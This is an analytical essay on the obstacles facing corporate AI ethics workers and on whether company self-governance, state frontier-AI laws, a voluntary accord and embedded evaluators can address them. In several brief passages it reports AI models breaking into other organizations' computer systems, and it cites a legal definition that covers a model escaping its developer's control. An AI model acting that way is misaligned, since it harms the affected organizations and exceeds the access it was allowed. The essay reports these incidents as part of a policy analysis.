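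Participants who read the sticky stories spent an average of 16.6 minutes on the second task, up from 5.4 on the first. Those who read the plain stories went from 7.5 to 8.3. The sticky-story group also identified an average of 1.38 new categories of harm, compared with 0.31 for the plain-story group. Everyone first did the task without stories, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the change within each group, but not easily the large difference between the groups.

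The experiment supports only the narrow conclusion that a good example can make a reluctant engineer think harder for an hour. Nahar and colleagues wrote to 25 participants two months later, and nine replied. Six of the nine had read sticky stories, and they described changes to their work, such as recruiting a more varied group of people for data collection, but nobody checked whether their models improved. The observations at the organization may matter more for Ali's argument, because they suggest that giving ethics workers support and a formal process is not enough if their colleagues treat the process as paperwork. Deadlines were still part of the problem, since project teams gave client work priority.

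Dealing with this resistance is tiring. For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine people who design, develop or govern AI systems about the causes of bias. Several described what the dissertation calls emotional and moral fatigue, the strain of repeatedly raising fairness in organizations that reward output. One said you get tired of bringing it up "when every meeting ends with KPIs and deadlines" (key performance indicators, the targets by which companies judge staff). Another spoke of having to be "the conscience in the room".

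Women and members of racial minorities reported more strain when colleagues expected them to represent inclusive views on otherwise homogeneous teams. Their accounts resemble Ayesha's in Ali's study, but add exhaustion to the career risk that Ali emphasized. Malone-Gawu interviewed nine people, too few to show how common the fatigue is or to compare groups reliably. The finding was also supplementary to the dissertation's three research questions.

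### The review of 161 studies

The broadest evidence comes from a review that Deng and colleagues published in August 2026. It covers 161 peer-reviewed studies of people in industry whose work touches on responsible AI. Most of the studies are recent, with two from 2019, 37 from 2023 and 49 from 2024. The search for studies ended in August 2025. The participants include engineers, designers and managers as well as ethics workers, so the review describes how companies do this work more than what it is like to do it full-time.

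Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, part of a company that dismissed the last members of its ethics and society team in 2023. There is no obvious sign that the authors went easy on employers, and they call the lack of organizational support perhaps the most salient challenge in the whole literature. Their closeness to the research they reviewed may matter more. All nine had published studies that qualified for the review, and they started from 45 papers they already knew before searching databases for others. Three of them also worked on the sticky-stories study.

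#### From lone advocates to routine procedures

Deng and colleagues found that, in the earlier studies, responsible AI usually depended on individuals who cared about it. Many participants had never tested a model for fairness. Some who found bias did so "by happenstance", and others started checking after a chat at the water cooler. Companies seldom documented their models with ethics in mind, and few developers had heard of the free software researchers had written to measure fairness.

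Studies published since 2023 describe more organized ethics work. Companies have created jobs such as responsible-AI engineer and AI ethics specialist. Some developers now test for fairness out of habit, especially where their employer supports it, and many teams look for bias in training data while they are still defining the problem. Some companies have turned voluntary guidelines into compulsory checklists and internal audits. At a few, good documentation counts towards employees' performance targets, which gives them a reason besides conviction to write it.

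Only a small minority of Ali's interviewees worked at companies with required impact assessments, but the review suggests that such procedures later became more common. Gabriel's complaint that projects reached ethics review too late may also be less typical now. Ali probably did her study near the end of the period when companies improvised their ethics work, though the review gives no figure for how many have stopped doing so.

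These studies may overstate the shift. Most of them drew on interviews with different people at different companies, and later researchers may have found more formal roles partly because they could now search for people by job title. Meta, Twitter, Microsoft and Twitch also made cuts to their responsible-AI teams in the same period. Both trends can be real, since a company can keep a fairness test after dismissing the team that designed it. But a study that recruits people who currently hold such jobs will miss those who have lost them.

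Emmanuelle Vaast's 2025 study avoids part of this problem. Vaast interviewed the same 26 AI practitioners in 2020 and 2023, so a change in the sample can't explain the result. According to Deng and colleagues, the practitioners perceived a broader shift towards treating AI ethics as important, whatever their own experience of responsible AI. This is good evidence that attitudes around them changed, but weaker evidence about what their companies did. The review also lists the study among those whose participants feared that ethics procedures were turning into box-ticking.

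#### Support that has not kept pace

More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. The complaint appears in studies from 2019 to 2025, so the new job titles have not ended it. Ethics workers still have to work within budgets and schedules set by product teams, which often leaves time only for superficial testing. Leaders push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch, and managers with open positions tend to use them for product development.

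Participants in several studies said that colleagues avoided responsible AI for these reasons and chose work with better resources. Those who stayed often took on tasks beyond their formal roles, which the studies link to burnout. The work is even harder at start-ups, because a small company struggling to survive may have no one available to test a model for bias. Ali interviewed people at large firms, so her study could not have shown this.

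These findings agree closely with Ali's. Deng and colleagues cite her paper and two others for the finding that ethics jobs are often insecure. They also cite it, among several references, for the arguments that win support from leaders, such as the risk of breaking a future law or the long-term value of customers' trust. They don't use her concepts of "ethics entrepreneur" or "individualization of risk", and they cite studies from 2019 and 2020 when they mention decoupling, so her evidence has become a larger part of the general account of the field than her theory.

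Companies may have found it easier to add procedures than to give anyone power over a launch, which would explain how the two halves of the review fit together. Some of the studies suggest this. Companies rarely have review boards for algorithms, and those that exist often lack clear authority or resources. Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which an organization sets up committees and paperwork without changing its decisions. This resembles the gap between practice and outcome that Bromley and Powell described.

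### Why the obstacles are easier to show than the effects

Interviews were the main method in 106 of the 161 studies, with an average of 27 participants. Surveys appeared in 28 papers and workshops in 26, with some overlap. Only three papers used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches and questions people as they work, and two ran controlled experiments.

Interviews are a good way to learn about obstacles, because someone whose request for more time was refused knows it happened and often knows what reason the manager gave. But to learn whether ethics work made a product fairer, a researcher would need to test the product before and after the change, and ideally compare it with a similar product made without ethics work. Companies rarely give outsiders that access. Even an ethics worker with full access may struggle to point to a success, because harms that the team prevented never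 happened and so can't be counted.

The way Deng and colleagues chose papers adds to the imbalance. They left out studies that test a tool without human participants and case studies without interviews or surveys, including one on fairness work at LinkedIn. That was reasonable for a review of people's experiences, but the excluded papers probably contain some of the evidence about products, so the review can't show that such evidence doesn't exist.

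The 120 papers also shouldn't be treated as 120 independent confirmations, because many are open to the same selection problems as Ali's study, and the papers concentrate on the West. Deng and colleagues give the share of studies with American participants as about 80% in one place and 38% in another, but they count only nine papers with participants from Asia. Still, engineers, designers and ethics workers have made the same complaint over six years, in surveys as well as interviews, and bad sampling alone is unlikely to explain that.

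The biggest gap today is research on the companies at the front of AI development. Most of the studies cover older kinds of AI, such as systems that score or classify people, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to generative AI. They call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, preferably by people who can stay long enough to watch decisions being made.

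## What the findings imply for company self-governance

Under self-governance, a company controls the risks of its own AI through principles, teams and reviews that it sets up and can abolish. Ali and her co-authors did not set out to judge whether this works, but their findings, combined with the cuts of 2022 and 2023, suggest an argument against relying on it. Ethics workers without authority depend on the goodwill of company leaders, who are rewarded by investors for launching products and can dissolve the ethics team when it gets in the way. So having a responsible-AI team is weak evidence that a company will hold back a harmful product.

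### How well the argument holds up

The interviews support the claim about goodwill, except at the few companies that required an early impact assessment and a committee's approval for sensitive uses. People who described this process to Ali and colleagues usually liked it and saw it as "checks and balances" on projects that might otherwise have slipped through. An ethics worker at such a company doesn't need a friendly product manager to be heard. Later research suggests that such reviews have become more common. However, the paper gives no example of a committee rejecting a product, and the leaders who create a committee can presumably overrule it.

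The evidence about leaders' incentives is weaker because it comes mostly from their subordinates. Leaders also have reasons to be careful, such as lawsuits and bad publicity. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". This shows some restraint, but it delayed a sale of shares, not a product. In the same week, OpenAI announced many new products, and the New York Times reported that its executives had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company months before OpenAI's models started attacking other organizations' computers. Those warnings were about safety, not fairness, but the people who gave them seem to have had the same problem as Ali's interviewees, who could advise leaders but not overrule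 them.

The cuts show that company leaders can dissolve a responsible-AI team, as they can any other department. Few American laws in 2022 and 2023 required anyone to review an AI product for fairness, so when a company cut its team, the team's reviews could end too. By contrast, a listed company that dismissed its accountants would still be legally required to publish audited accounts.

The conclusion therefore holds in a modest form. A team without power can still solve problems that take little time or money, and a company that pays for a team probably cares more about ethics than one that doesn't. A record of launches that a review delayed or stopped would be better evidence of restraint than the existence of a team. The claim that regulation would do better needs its own evidence.

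### What companies publish and what they show

The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that rates large companies on their social impact, checks what 200 influential technology companies disclose about AI. In 2025, 77 of them had published AI principles, according to the Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, but only 24 explained how they govern AI internally. None showed that it had carried out a comprehensive human rights impact assessment, a study of whose rights a company's AI systems could harm and how. The closest was an assessment Microsoft commissioned of the technologies it licenses to law enforcement agencies.

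These figures measure disclosure, and a company may do more than it publishes. The list also includes chipmakers and telephone companies, which have little in common with most of the employers in Ali's study. But outsiders have to judge self-governance by what companies disclose. Even if all 24 companies that explain their governance are among the 77 with principles, they make up less than a third of that group.

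Companies also seem to need prompting even to publish AI principles. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) describes an investor coalition that began asking 44 companies to do so in 2022. Within a year and a half, 19 of them had published principles for the first time. The alliance convened the coalition, so it was assessing its own work, but it says some companies privately confirmed the coalition's influence. Investors had less success with the five largest companies, of which only Microsoft was actively talking to the coalition in November 2025. Microsoft had closed its ethics and society team two years earlier, so a company that talks to investors doesn't necessarily protect its ethics workers.

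The same report describes one of the better examples of self-governance. The German software company SAP requires an ethics assessment for all its AI projects, prohibits some uses outright and has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years. The process can lead SAP to decline a project, but the alliance doesn't say how often it has, which would be the most useful number for judging whether the assessment restrains the company.

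### What Ali and her co-authors recommended

The paper's first remedies are for company leaders, who should make reviews compulsory early in development, fund the work and give ethics workers the authority to require changes before a launch. Product teams would also need a reason to cooperate. The paper doesn't include a reward scheme, but its findings suggest one. If fairness counted towards the targets used to decide promotions, product managers would no longer lose out by fixing a problem.

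In the policy brief of December 2023, Ali and colleagues turned to governments. They recommended:

- regulation, ideally with financial penalties, so that leaders take ethics seriously
- a legal requirement to bring ethics work into the early stages of a project
- stronger whistleblower protection, from companies as well as governments
- policies that help ethics workers keep AI out of new uses that raise major ethical concerns

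The last of these would help where an ethics worker can't present the advice as a matter of product quality.

The interviewees agreed that regulation would change leaders' behaviour, but this was a prediction. The brief describes the sector at the time as "fairly unregulated", so few of them can have seen regulatory penalties in effect. *Minimum Viable Ethics* offers some support, since its interviewees found that a legal requirement was the argument most likely to persuade a product team.

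Ali's interviewees also wanted legal standards for guidance. Khan, who had spent many years at a large technology company, said that the field still had to define "what it means for something to be socially beneficial". Engineers kept asking what fairness score they had to reach, and a law could set one. But the authors warn that fixed thresholds could do harm, because a measure that suits one product may be wrong for another. They have a similar concern about uniform rules, such as requiring every platform to collect demographic information about its users. The brief does not resolve this tension. Requiring each company to choose, publish and defend its own threshold could reduce it.

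Interviewees also had mixed feelings about checklists. They thought a checklist would not fix anything by itself but could alert expert reviewers, who would then have a proper conversation with the product team. Where there are no such experts, or they have no time, it can easily become box-ticking. Many cited computer security and privacy as fields where formal checks had worked. Ali and colleagues point out that even there, earlier studies found companies still relying on individual champions within software teams. Formal processes would probably reduce ethics workers' need for persuasion but not end it.

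### State laws

Three American states have since passed laws on frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose AI models. All three laws focus on the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and only the state's attorney general can enforce them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they review risk assessments before deciding to release a model. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), also bans materially misleading statements about the framework and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.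 The law comes close to outlawing the gap between policy and practice for catastrophic risk, but each company writes its own framework and can limit what it commits to.

SB 53 also addresses the individualization of risk. It bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety incidents who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to a manager. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them monthly on any report they make, and share the reports with directors every quarter. Dave, who quit because he lacked such protection, might have benefited from a similar arrangement.

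He probably would not have qualified for this law's protection, though. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage in one of a few listed ways, such as a model escaping its developer's control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that the law leaves out contractors and that the state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000, though a whistleblower can also sue for damages. An older California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be illegal. That could cover unlawful discrimination, but many of the problems Ali's interviewees raised may have been legal.

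SB 53 leaves the three everyday barriers largely in place. It gives staff a legal reason to insist on a risk assessment before a launch, but no say over the launch date. Its penalties attach a dollar cost to ignoring a risk, the kind of figure James's team could not find, but $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Companies can still reorganize as they choose. If a reorganization materially changed the published framework, the company would have to publicly explain the change within 30 days, but it could still go ahead.

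New York's RAISE Act follows the same template and takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Like SB 53, the act gives safety staff a legal argument against a launch deadline. Prompt incident reports help the authorities, but they come after something has gone wrong and do not address promotion targets or reorganizations.

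Illinois passed its law in July 2026. Unlike the other two, it requires developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent third party each year, starting in 2028, to audit their compliance. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from asking companies to document their processes to making them demonstrate that the processes work. The audit requirement is a good answer to decoupling, and it should also take some pressure off employees, because an auditor can report a broken promise without risking a promotion. The law separately protects employees who raise safety concerns. But an annual audit covers what the company has already done and can't delay an upcoming launch, and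 the company chooses its auditor.

### Voluntary promises and outside evaluators

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) and the president of OpenAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the companies promised to form the team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. They also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the January date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to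 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The board committee is the most promising layer for addressing the barriers Ali found. Her interviewees lacked support from leadership, and a team that reports to independent directors can appeal to them when a product manager refuses to listen. The promise to form a team is worth less, because her findings call into question how much a team's existence proves. The accord doesn't change launch dates or promotion targets, and a signatory could eliminate the new team in a 2027 reorganization without breaking any law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Microsoft and Amazon, which both cut responsible-AI teams in 2023, are not among the six signatories.

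Drawing on Bromley and Powell, Ali and colleagues wrote that decoupling tends to produce perpetual reform, in which an organization keeps changing, either in repeated bursts or gradually, without reaching a stable new arrangement. Creating new teams three years after a round of cuts fits that description. A simpler explanation is that the companies were responding to recent incidents in which several of the signatories' models broke into other organizations' systems.

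Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says six staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations. These organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

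These evaluators don't depend on the company for a promotion, so they can raise a problem at less personal risk than an employee. They may also see a model early enough for their advice to matter, which Ali's interviewees often did not. But neither announcement gives them the power to stop a launch, and they need the company's continued permission to be there. They could lose their contacts in a reorganization as easily as James lost his.

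### Severe risks and everyday ones

Nearly all of these measures concern disasters, while Ali's interviewees worked largely on fairness. A recommendation system that gave Black users worse results for years would not count as a catastrophic risk in California, however many people it affected. The accord covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain unauthorized access to systems. So the measures offer more to the safety teams in the 2026 reports than to the ethics workers in Ali's study. Fairness work could even lose money and staff if companies shift them towards what the law requires, though there is no direct evidence yet that this has happened.

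The World Benchmarking Alliance argues in *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026) that how companies manage AI's effects on jobs, credit, health care and surveillance deserves as much attention as the safety of frontier models. It contrasts the American approach with the European Union's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk.

### The case for letting companies govern themselves

Companies know their own products best. Ali's interviewees said that the product team often held the expertise on a model, so it was a problem when product teams tried to hand all the ethics work to someone else. A regulator would be even further from that expertise. Companies can also act before a product exists, when changes are easier to make, and they can fit a fairness test to a particular use instead of applying the uniform threshold that Ali and colleagues warn against.

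Self-governance can also move faster than legislation. Illinois passed its law in 2026 but delayed the audits until 2028, which MultiState notes leaves time to develop the auditing expertise the law needs. California has told a state department to review the main definitions in its own law every year in case the technology outgrows them. In the meantime, self-governance is often the only protection against harms that no law covers.

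Voluntary practice can also become law. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks on their own, and it made the practice compulsory because not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail. This supports the case for self-governance, since the companies developed a useful practice before the state required it, but also the case for regulation, since some of them did it poorly while it was voluntary.

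Expertise, access and speed are good reasons to do ethics work inside companies. They are weaker reasons to let companies decide whether to do it at all, because companies would keep their expertise and access even if the law required them to carry out an early review and show an outsider the result. The argument about speed is harder to answer, since a badly drafted rule can last for years. But speed helps only if the company uses it to stop a harmful product, and Ali's interviewees mostly described companies that launched products quickly and were slow to listen to concerns about them.
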